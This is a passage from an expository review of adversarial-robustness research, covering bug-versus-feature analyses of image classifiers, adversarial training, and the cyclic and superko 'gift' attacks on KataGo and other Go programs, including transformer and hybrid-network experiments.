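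Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. The usual attack follows the gradient of the attacked network towards the wrong class. He added a term to the attack's objective that keeps ten other networks, trained the same way from different starting weights, confident in the right class. The attack then has to find a change that makes only the attacked network misclassify the image.

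The next table compares the two attacks on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255. The last two rows are for new networks trained on the altered images with next-class labels.

| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfers to a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network gives the next-class label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

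A network has weaknesses that correspond to no useful pattern in the data, and an attacker who looks for them finds them almost every time. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is consistent with their claim that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because fragile but useful features would remain. They add that Nakkiran's examples don't fool other networks, and that training on them doesn't teach a network to classify ordinary images. In their view, this strengthens the link they had proposed between transfer and useful features. But his figures for the usual attack weaken the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that a network trained on next-class images relies more on fragile features than on visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues measured 43.7% for fragile features and 16.2% for visible ones. Nakkiran, with a smaller network and a different limit on the alterations, measured 23.7% for fragile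 features and 40.4% for visible ones.

He also gave a toy example in which the data have no fragile features. The images are either all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The architecture and the loss were the same both times, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

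Real data sets contain wrong labels too. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found several in MNIST and CIFAR, and found that robustly trained networks fail to fit some of them. However, removing the wrong labels did not make ordinary networks robust. They attributed part of the remaining weakness to standard training's inductive bias toward simple boundaries between classes.

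Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how much of ordinary vulnerability comes from bugs and how much from useful features. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different starting weights. They measured how far a successful alteration moved the average output of those four, as a fraction of the usual difference in output between images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also assign the altered image to a different class, while a score near 0 means that the alteration exploits a quirk of the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful alterations on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

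| Limit on each pixel value | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Ordinary training: share below 0.1 | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: share below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

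Against an ordinary network, then, very small attacks mostly exploit bugs, and attacks of the usual size almost never do. These shares describe only the examples a standard attack finds, not all those that exist, since Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time at 8/255 using only bugs. The cut-off of 0.1 is also a choice, and the researchers think the two types of example lie on a continuous scale.

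A bigger problem for the question of cause is that the four comparison networks had the same architecture, loss and data as the attacked one. A weakness that every ResNet-50 acquires because of its layers would therefore score close to 1 and count as a feature of the data. The score separates weaknesses peculiar to one training run from those that all the runs share, but it cannot show whether the shared ones come from the images or from the network.

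Crawford and colleagues found that one change of loss, sharpness-aware minimisation, mainly affects the bugs. It penalises a network if small changes to its weights would raise the loss. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed to alter the features that the networks share. That change was still about 0.013 per pixel value on average, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

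### Self-supervised and generative objectives

Li and colleagues also tested whether fragile features are useful to a network that is not learning to classify. They trained networks on control sets like the one described above, which keep only the features of an ordinary supervised classifier, and divided the accuracy by the same objective's accuracy on normal images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the ratio was 0.65 for supervised training and 0.14 for diffusion training. With robust sets, the ratios were 0.88 and 0.86, respectively. The researchers conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one objective rather than real features of the images.

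The fragile features suited supervised training best, which is not very surprising because they came from supervised networks. When Li and colleagues extracted fragile features from the other networks, each set again worked best for the objective it came from. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive training and 18.7% under supervised training. I read this as evidence that images contain many fragile patterns and that the objective affects which ones a network learns. The architecture may also affect this, because the masked-modelling network was a ViT and the diffusion network was a U-Net, a CNN that outputs images.

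None of these objectives produced a robust classifier. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the supervised network on CIFAR-10 had 0% robust accuracy, and the networks trained to reconstruct images, by masking or diffusion, did only slightly better. Those networks learned generatively, but their predictions still came from a layer trained to classify. A fully generative classifier instead learns how the images of each class are distributed, and assigns each image to the class under which it is most likely.

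Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple classifier of this sort, for two classes that each follow a normal distribution. Suppose each input has two features. One has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The other has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier built from these exact distributions weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 250. It is almost always right, but an alteration of length 0.2, mostly to the second feature, cuts its accuracy to less than 0.01%. A rule that uses only the first feature is right 97.7% of the time, and 94.5% under an attack of that length.

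The generative classifier here has learned the data perfectly and is still fragile, so a generative objective does not guarantee robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed training that instead maximises the likelihood of the worst altered inputs, using a slightly simplified problem and a weak enough adversary. The classifier then learns the true means but overestimates the variances, by the largest factor for the feature that varies least. In the example, this reduces the weight on the second feature relative to the first.

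### Adversarial training as a change of objective

Adversarial training minimises the robust risk, E[ max L(f(x + d), y) ], over the weights of f. Each training step approximates the maximum with an attack:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Alter each image with PGD to raise the loss. Ilyas and colleagues used seven moves along the gradient, each a fifth of the limit.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels.
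4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The network changes after each batch, so training computes new alterations for the next one. If each image is changed seven times in succession, a training step needs eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. In Go, adversarial training replaces the altered images with games against an opponent that exploits the current program.

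The earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones shows the effect of the new objective. The strong feature always equals the label, and each weak feature has an average agreement of 0.03 with the label. Under the simple loss, an ordinary training step raises each weight in proportion to its feature's agreement, so the weak features gain weight. If an adversary can shift every feature by 0.06 against the label, the strong feature's agreement falls to 0.94 and each weak feature's falls to −0.03. Each step under the new objective then lowers the weak features' weights until they reach zero.

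On real images, adversarial training has a larger effect than any change of architecture in the comparisons above. It raised the robust accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 0% to 70.9% at length 0.5, and that of Crawford and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 0.7% to 61.6% at 8/255. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) reports an increase from 0% to more than 42% for a ResNet-34. On the medical images of Mouton and colleagues, the same CNN had at most 0.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after ordinary training, and 57% to 74% after adversarial training.

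Ordinary accuracy fell in each case, by 2 to 12 points on the medical images, as expected if the networks had given up useful but fragile features. Such features can also mislead. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust network alone on 4.3%. Filtering out fine detail let the ordinary network get about a third of that 4.3% right. However, any two networks disagree on some images, so fragile features may not explain all of the 4.3%.

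Adversarial training also leaves a large gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that ordinary accuracy on new images usually exceeds 80% while robust accuracy is only about 50%, as it was for the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues. Changing the objective therefore removes much of the vulnerability but doesn't show what causes the rest, which could be too little data, the architecture or the search for weights.

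### Attacks missing from training

The formula penalizes a network only for failing against the alterations that the designer allowed. A network trained against small pixel changes can therefore rely on a feature that survives them but fails when the image is rotated. Engstrom and colleagues agree with critics that limited pixel changes are a very small part of what a classifier should withstand. Larger pixel changes also cause failures, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Crawford and colleagues fell from 61.6% robust accuracy at 8/255 to 14.2% at 16/255.

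In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) tested small networks on MNIST against attacks that the networks had not trained on. One attack, FGSM, changes every pixel by the full limit in a single step. A gentler attack changes only the most sensitive pixel by that much, and the others in proportion to their effect. At the largest limit, FGSM reduced accuracy by 85.6 points in ordinary networks, 72.1 points in networks trained on the gentler attack, and 32.6 points in networks trained on FGSM itself.

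This is weaker evidence about new types of attack than it seems, because both attacks have the same limit on each pixel. The maximum in the formula already covers FGSM, and the gentler attack approximated that maximum poorly. The networks were also tiny and trained on only 1,000 images of digits.

Adversarial training also gives some protection against changes that were not used in training. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and other distortions. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on these images from 24.9% to 45.8% for PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% for OctMNIST, but did not help on PneumoniaMNIST. However, no adversary chose the distortions to make the networks fail, and the adversarially trained networks still did much worse on them than on clean images (76.1% for PathMNIST and 72.6% for OctMNIST). Li and colleagues suggest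 adversarial training under several objectives at once. That would add more kinds of attack to training, but an attacker could still use one that was left out, and vulnerability to such attacks remains unsolved.

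## Go programs with the network replaced

The best-known weakness of Go programs is that they misjudge one kind of shape. This is easier to describe than an image classifier's mistake, which is hard to trace to a particular part of the network because nobody can list the features in a photograph. The creator of KataGo has proposed a way that convolutional layers could produce the Go programs' mistake, and two research teams have since replaced some or all of those layers.

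### Liberties, capture and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

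A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can fill only one eye at a time, and a stone placed there would have no liberties. When two groups that lack two eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the group with more liberties usually survives.

The cyclic attack makes a program lose a race of this kind:

1. The attacker builds a group and lets the program surround it.
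2. The program's surrounding stones join up to form a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling its liberties.
4. The program plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring, and the attacker captures it.

The ring is usually so large that capturing it decides the game. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

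The attacker learned this strategy in training, without the researchers designing it. They gave the attacker's network random weights and trained it on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's own moves as training data. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on chosen positions but did not need its weights. An untrained attacker would learn little from losing every game, so its first opponent was an early version of KataGo that did not search, and the researchers moved on to stronger versions as the attacker improved.

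The first successful attacker used a cruder trick. A game ends when both players pass, and this attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker, which discovered the ring after using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

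### The same weakness in other programs

This attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had not trained against either program, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Both programs are superhuman and the attacker loses to amateurs, so even a few wins point to a flaw, as a member of the team argued in an online discussion with David Wu, KataGo's creator. A person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the top 250.

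The rates are probably low because the attacker wasn't trained against these programs. Wu gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged groups that formed rings. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the attack from the attacker's game records and beat KataGo and Leela Zero without computer help, with each program searching 100,000 visits per move. Other players have used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

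The programs with public code all use CNNs and learned through self-play with search, following the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The spread of the attack therefore suggests a shared cause, but does not show whether that cause is the network or the training. The same problem arises when attacks transfer between image classifiers.

### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's three-by-three filters, which let each convolution pass information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, the network could pass running totals from stone to stone over many layers. At each stone, it would take the count from one neighbour, add that stone's liberties and pass the sum to the next. Its estimate for the whole group at any stone would be that stone's own liberties plus the counts arriving from every side.

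Suppose 24 black stones form a chain with two ends, and six of them each touch one empty point that no other stone touches, so the group has six liberties. If a stone has no liberties of its own and three of the group's liberties on each side, a count of 3 reaches it from each direction, and the two counts add up to the correct total of 6.

If the two ends join to form a ring with the same six liberties, the clockwise count passes all 23 other stones before it reaches this one, so it arrives as 6. The anticlockwise count also arrives as 6. The total is then 12, although the group still has only six liberties. Another lap in each direction would raise the total to 24.

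Such an error would matter most in a capturing race. If the ring has six liberties and the white stones around it have eight, Black is behind and must act early to save the ring. With a count of 12, Black would appear well ahead, so a program that relied on that count would play elsewhere, as KataGo does.

Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu also described the method as a walk along the group in every direction, with the network adding up liberties or eyes until the group ends, but a ring has no end. To count correctly, the network would have to record which stones it had already included, which takes extra capacity and is harder to learn. Wu notes that programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected points and forget to mark the ones already visited. The code then works on branching shapes but fails on loops.

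Training rarely penalises the simpler count. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them. The hypothesis therefore depends on both the architecture, which makes the wrong count easy to learn, and the training distribution, which seldom includes positions where that count fails.

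Two observations support the idea that the closed ring itself causes the misjudgement. Wu edited many of the misjudged positions so that the program's stones no longer linked back to themselves but still surrounded the attacker's group. The misjudgement disappeared, whether most of the liberties were inside or outside. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. A few channels differed sharply at layer 26, but earlier layers showed no comparable pattern.

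Neither observation shows that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data were the main explanation, even if he had the details wrong. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

The interview also describes another shortcut that fails on rings. A false eye is one that the opponent can eventually force the owner to fill, and an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, the stones on either side of such an eye are also connected around the rest of the ring, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. This shortcut would make a ring look weaker than it is, but the attack depends on rings looking stronger than they are, so double-counted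 liberties fit the attack better.

KataGo's network can also combine information from the whole board within a single layer. Wu added components for this because a good local move may depend on a fight in the opposite corner. AlphaZero's network had no such components, and the weakness occurs both in KataGo and in ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of AlphaZero. This is evidence against the explanation that the networks misjudge rings because they cannot combine information from the whole board at once. However, a summary of the whole board may not show which stones belong to which group, so KataGo may still have to count from stone to stone.

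The number of layers also matters. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that a network with only six blocks of layers may be unusually weak at races and very large groups, because it has too few layers to carry information across the whole board. With two convolutions per block, information would travel about 12 points, but crossing the board takes 18. KataGo's strongest networks are much deeper and still misjudge rings, so too few layers cannot be the main cause of that weakness in them.

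If convolutions were essential to the mistake, a network without them should evaluate rings correctly. Wu proposed the hypothesis without knowing anyone who had tried a transformer in Go, and thought the result could go either way.

### A transformer trained on its own games

Tseng and colleagues ran this test by following a training recipe similar to KataGo's but replacing the CNN with a 16-layer ViT. Their program learned only from games it played against itself. Earlier transformers for Go had learned from games played by people or by CNN programs, and could have picked up a CNN's mistakes from its games.

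Training the ViT program took 563 days of computation on a V100 graphics processor, less than 4% of the computation used to train the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. The ViT program learned more slowly than a CNN and was weaker given the same computation per move. At 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was still comparable to those of the strongest professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players at 65,536 visits.

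The table sets the ViT program's results against the original and the retrained cyclic attacker beside those for CNN programs.

| Program | Network | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (2022) | CNN | Trained against KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | CNN | Same attacker, no further training | Superhuman setting | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | CNN | Same attacker, no further training | Superhuman setting | 3.5% |
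| ViT program | ViT | Same attacker, no further training | 512 | 2.5% |
| ViT program | ViT | Retrained against the ViT program | 65,536 | 78% |

Without retraining, the attacker had a success rate of only 2.5% against the ViT program, but it did about as well against ELF OpenGo, which is a CNN. The low rate is therefore not evidence that the transformer is safer.

Pelrine also beat the ViT program by hand while it searched with 65,536 visits per move. According to *Vision transformer*, the team's web page about the experiment, Pelrine set up the group for the inside of the ring by move 56, began filling the ring's liberties around move 176, and made the capture unavoidable by move 208. The program misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, where information has much less distance to travel.

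The loss to a professional suggests that the ViT program, a transformer trained through self-play, shared a second weakness with CNN programs. It lost its first game against Ryan Li after misplaying the "flying dagger", a complicated corner pattern that earlier programs were also known to misplay. It won the second game, in which Li agreed to avoid the pattern. KataGo's developers had corrected this weakness by adding hand-made positions to its training, but the ViT program had no such positions. One game is little evidence, and the pattern is hard for anyone.

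Tseng and colleagues conclude from these results that "CNN architectures are not the cause of the cyclic vulnerability". They leave open whether some other design, such as a ViT with many more layers, would avoid the weakness. They see AlphaZero-style training, or deep learning in general, as the likely shared cause. *Vision transformer* omits the caveat about other architectures.

The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions, but convolutions may still contribute to it in programs that have them, because similar mistakes can have different causes. The researchers also had no CNN of equal strength, trained with the same amount of computation and attacked with the same effort, so they could not measure whether the ViT was somewhat harder to exploit.

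The retrained attacker did play differently, building smaller groups inside the ring and leaving the board crowded. A commenter on the team's post, *Beyond the Board*, had suspected that convolutions caused the vulnerability. The commenter accepted that this was wrong but suggested that the original form of the attack might have relied partly on convolutions. That is possible, but attackers retrained against CNN versions of KataGo also changed the size and contents of the ring, so the different style is weak evidence that the cause was different.

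Attention did not solve the problem, even though it can relate any two points on the board within one layer. Counting a group's liberties requires identifying which stones belong to the group, and two stones can be connected through a long chain of others. A transformer still has to trace that chain, perhaps over several layers. A shortcut that fails on rings may be easier to learn here too, especially if large rings are rare in the training games. Nobody has shown which method the ViT program uses.

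### Mixing convolution and attention

An experiment with a mixed network found that architecture had a much larger effect. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. The design is meant to let convolutions recognise local shapes and attention then connect distant parts of the board. The researchers compared their full-board version, which has seven convolutional and three transformer blocks, with a network of ten convolutional blocks.

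In tests on small boards, the order of the blocks made a large difference to playing strength. Each network had six blocks and learned through self-play, and the researchers measured how often it beat a set of KataGo networks. The network with six convolutional blocks won 54.6% of games, and the one with six transformer blocks won 39.9%. The best design, which a comparison between one CNN and one ViT would have missed, used two convolutional blocks followed by a transformer block, then the same three again, and won 60.8%. A network with the same number of each type, but with the four convolutional blocks between the two transformer blocks, won only 43.9%.

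Self-play on the full 19-by-19 board would have required too much computation, so both networks learned from the same million games by strong human players on Tygem, an online Go server. The researchers then took 24 openings, each already containing a circular pattern, from games between the original cyclic attacker and KataGo. Each network played the attacker 30 times from each opening, playing 720 games in total.

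| | Ten convolutional blocks | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the cyclic attacker | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Average error about who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Games won against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

Detailed results from Ju and colleagues show that the mixed network lost less often from each of the 24 openings, so a few easy positions do not explain the whole difference. The improvement was very uneven. From one opening, its losses fell from 70% to zero, and from another they fell only from six games to five.

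The second row of the table shows each network's error in predicting which player would own the stones in the ring at the end of the game. The network outputs a number between −1 for White and 1 for Black, and the error is the squared distance from the right answer. An error of 4 means that the network predicted the wrong owner with full confidence. The convolutional network's error was above 3.6 in 11 of the 24 games, so it often predicted the wrong owner with nearly full confidence. The mixed network had a lower error in 20 of the games, but its average of 1.07 is still poor, because a network that always answered 0, meaning undecided, would have an error of 1.

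A ladder is a sequence in which one player extends a chain of stones in a zigzag across the board while the other keeps it one move from capture. A single stone in the far corner can decide the result. The mixed network's advantage in judging ladders suggests that attention helped it combine distant information in general. It was also the stronger player, which may explain some of its better defence against the attacker, but its win rate against KataGo was only seven points higher, while its rate of losing to the attacker was 47 points lower. Size does not seem to explain the difference, because in the small-board networks each transformer block had fewer weights than the convolutional block it replaced.

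This is the strongest evidence from Go that architecture affects how vulnerable a program is. The two networks had the same number of blocks and learned from the same games, yet the one without the new layers lost about three times as often. The mixed network still lost almost a quarter of the games, so the new layers reduced the weakness without removing it.

The games started from prepared openings, so the test does not measure how often an attacker could lead either network into forming a ring from an empty board. Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker against their ViT program, but nobody did this for the mixed network, so the 23.91% figure does not show how that network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

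Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that only plays copies of itself may explore too little, and so keep a faulty way of judging groups. But the convolutional network of Ju and colleagues was trained on human games and still lost 70% of its games from these openings, so its weakness cannot come from self-play alone. If Wu is right, large rings in danger almost never occur in either human or self-play games, and this shortage of examples could produce the same mistake under both kinds of training.

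This also means the two experiments are compatible. The comparison by Ju and colleagues suggests that convolutions may make the faulty count easier to learn, but a pure transformer trained on equally few rings can also learn some faulty method. Wu said in an interview with Go Magic that CNNs can learn to judge most ring positions correctly once their training includes many examples, so convolution does not prevent the right answer in ordinary cases.

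### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. According to the log of its public training project, the first release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and they are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. On 25 August the developers added the first transformers to the main training run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. The run's strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. In September the developers wrote that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training.

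Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a cyclic attacker, retrained or not. The log records general playing strength, which is a poor guide to how well the networks handle rings, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the attack first beat it. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses Go games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights since it adopted the strongest of the new networks, but it gives no figures and does not mention rings.

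A good result against a retrained attacker would still be hard to attribute to the architecture, because KataGo's training has included positions with rings since late 2022 and the run's self-play games came from older networks until the switch. A clearer test would train a transformer, a CNN and a mixed network on the same games, without added ring positions, then train a new attacker against each with the same amount of computation.

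## Game programs with the training opponents changed

Changing the network has not made Go programs safe from cyclic attacks, since the ViT program and the mixed network both still lost games to them. The other possible cause is how these programs are trained. A program that learns through self-play plays only against itself, so its opponent misjudges the same positions it does. Several experiments have changed the opponent or the starting positions of the training games.

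### Measuring how much a strategy can lose

Exploitability applies to games in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Let u(o, s) be the average payoff to an opponent o who plays against strategy s, and let v be the payoff that the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

exploitability of s = max u(o, s) − v, taking the maximum over all opponents o

A strategy has an exploitability of 0 if no opponent can do better against it than against perfect play.

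In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Both sides have the same options, so v = 0.

| Strategy | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter paper, a quarter scissors | Paper | 0.25 |
| A third of each | Any | 0 |

Paper beats the uneven mix half the time and loses to it a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.25.

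Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program starts by always playing rock, and each new version trains only to beat the one before it. The second version always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so training appears to be succeeding, but each has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) points out that self-play can get stuck in a cycle like this. A program that kept all three versions and picked one at random for each game, with equal probability, would have an exploitability of 0 and would therefore have solved the game.

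Go has a similar loop. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the original cyclic attacker, and that attacker beats KataGo. Nobody can compute the maximum score over all Go opponents, but any attacker's score gives a lower bound. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, then v = 0. The attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, for an average score of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.94.

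Exploitability doesn't measure how hard the winning opponent is to find, so Tseng and colleagues also measure the computation needed to train an attacker, as a percentage of the computation used to train the defending program. A copy of the defending program would win half its games against it and take 100% of that computation to train from scratch. A program is therefore weak in this sense if an attacker trained with much less computation wins about half its games or more.

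### Wrong opponents or rare positions

Self-play could leave the ring weakness in place for either of two reasons. First, KataGo may be training against the wrong opponent. If both sides evaluate a large ring as safe, neither is likely to attack one, and more games of the same kind will not correct the error. Second, rings may be too rare in training. In that case the opponent doesn't matter, and the network would learn to evaluate rings if enough of them came up.

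The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If ring positions are too rare in training, starting some self-play games from them should be enough. If the problem is the opponent, the program needs to play against an attacker that looks for its mistakes. In practice, training against an attacker also adds ring positions, so its success would be consistent with both explanations.

Czempin and Gleave mention two more possibilities. The learning algorithm may settle on a strategy that no small change improves, or the network may be unable to represent the best strategy.

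### Starting games from ring positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the original cyclic attack. Go players online then found other ring positions that the program misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still played against itself in these games, so this is close to a pure test of the rare-position explanation.

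The original attacker stopped winning, but retraining it with 8% of the computation used for the defence restored its win rate to 92%. Tseng and colleagues give no search setting with the 92% figure, and win rates depend heavily on it. The next table shows attackers trained or retrained against successive KataGo networks.

| KataGo network | Time with added ring positions | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
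|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts and schedules of training, and KataGo moved to a new network design during 2023, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that the added positions made KataGo weaker. But there is no evidence in the table that another year of added positions made a new attack harder.

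The repairs did not extend far beyond the attacks they targeted. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the latest attackers, and the one that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker in the last row, which builds a larger ring. They started from an earlier attacker and used 293 days of computation on a V100 graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 days in total for the KataGo network. The new attacker also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained against that network. The December network therefore already had the weakness to larger rings, and the added positions did not remove it.

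The defence may have reduced the number of ways an attacker could win. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that few other shapes still worked reliably. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the team's web page about these attacks, Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack by hand, with the program searching 512 visits. Pelrine copied the larger-ring attack after only two failures, at 4,096 visits.

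### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for an attack that did not use rings. They took an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had discovered the ring, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This attacker won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, well above the number KataGo needs to be superhuman. Its training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

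The attack exploits superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. The rule exists to prevent endless games. The attack ends like this:

1. KataGo places a stone next to one of its own for no benefit, which lets the attacker capture both.
2. The attacker captures the two stones by playing one.
3. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the board to how it looked before step 1, so superko forbids it.
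4. The attacker uses the time to make a second eye, which saves a group that should have died.

In one game on the team's web page, KataGo first offered such a gift at move 206, when it did no harm. It did so again at move 344, when a large group depended on the result.

KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. When Wu changed the superko rule in the network's input for these positions, its predictions stayed the same, so it had apparently not learned that the rule matters there. Wu's explanation is that the choice of superko rule almost never changes the right move. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where the extra stone is usually harmless.

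This claim about the data is stronger than saying that the exception is rare. The ordinary games contain many positions that look like the gift, and in nearly all of them a network that ignores superko gets the right answer. Learning the exception would therefore do little to lower the average error that training minimises.

The gift is also easier than the ring for search to correct. KataGo needs to look only two or three moves ahead to detect the problem, and the attack weakens as visits increase. Pelrine reproduced it at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The team's next attacker went back to rings, so this result does not show whether a retrained gift attacker would succeed.

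### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues changed the opponent as well as the positions by alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. They began with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained a new attacker against the improved program.

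KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. It did not learn to handle rings in general. The attacker from the ninth round won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This attacker also beat the programs from all the earlier rounds. Training it took 26% as much computation as training the final program and the earlier attackers combined.

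The researchers trained two more attackers that had never met the intermediate programs. At 512 visits the attackers won 81% and 91% of games, but at 4,096 they won 4% and 5%. The original cyclic attacker had improved rapidly against KataGo at high visits, so the defence made some attacks harder to extend to deeper search. But training outcomes varied so much that this is weak evidence about attacks in general. An attacker could make little progress for hundreds of days of computation and then suddenly find a working strategy.

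Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 processor-days and training the defences took 282. Because training attackers took so much computation, those in rounds five to eight practised only against programs searching at most 64 visits. Some defences therefore trained against attackers that were weak against programs that searched more. A longer contest with stronger attackers might have given a better result.

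The defended program also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the network it had started from when each side used 4,096 visits. In the image model of Tsipras and colleagues, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Go has no such built-in conflict, because a perfect player would be strong against every opponent, so the loss here must come from the training or the network.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that added examples have corrected most of KataGo's old errors about rings, but that the general problem is unsolved because there are too many special cases. The groups may have many or few liberties and may share some of them, their eyes may be large or small, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. Ten such yes-or-no questions would distinguish 1,024 types of position. The defence has to cover all of them because an attacker needs only one that KataGo misjudges.

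People don't seem to need examples of every type of attack. Amateurs can defend against all the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues found, usually by capturing the attacker's group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

### Populations of opponents

A population of training opponents might include the missing ones without anyone writing positions by hand. Czempin and Gleave trained a program against several opponents at once, each with the same network design but different starting weights. They alternated between improving the opponents and improving the program, then trained new attackers against the finished program. They compared this program with a self-play program of the same design trained for the same number of steps, so the opponents were the main difference.

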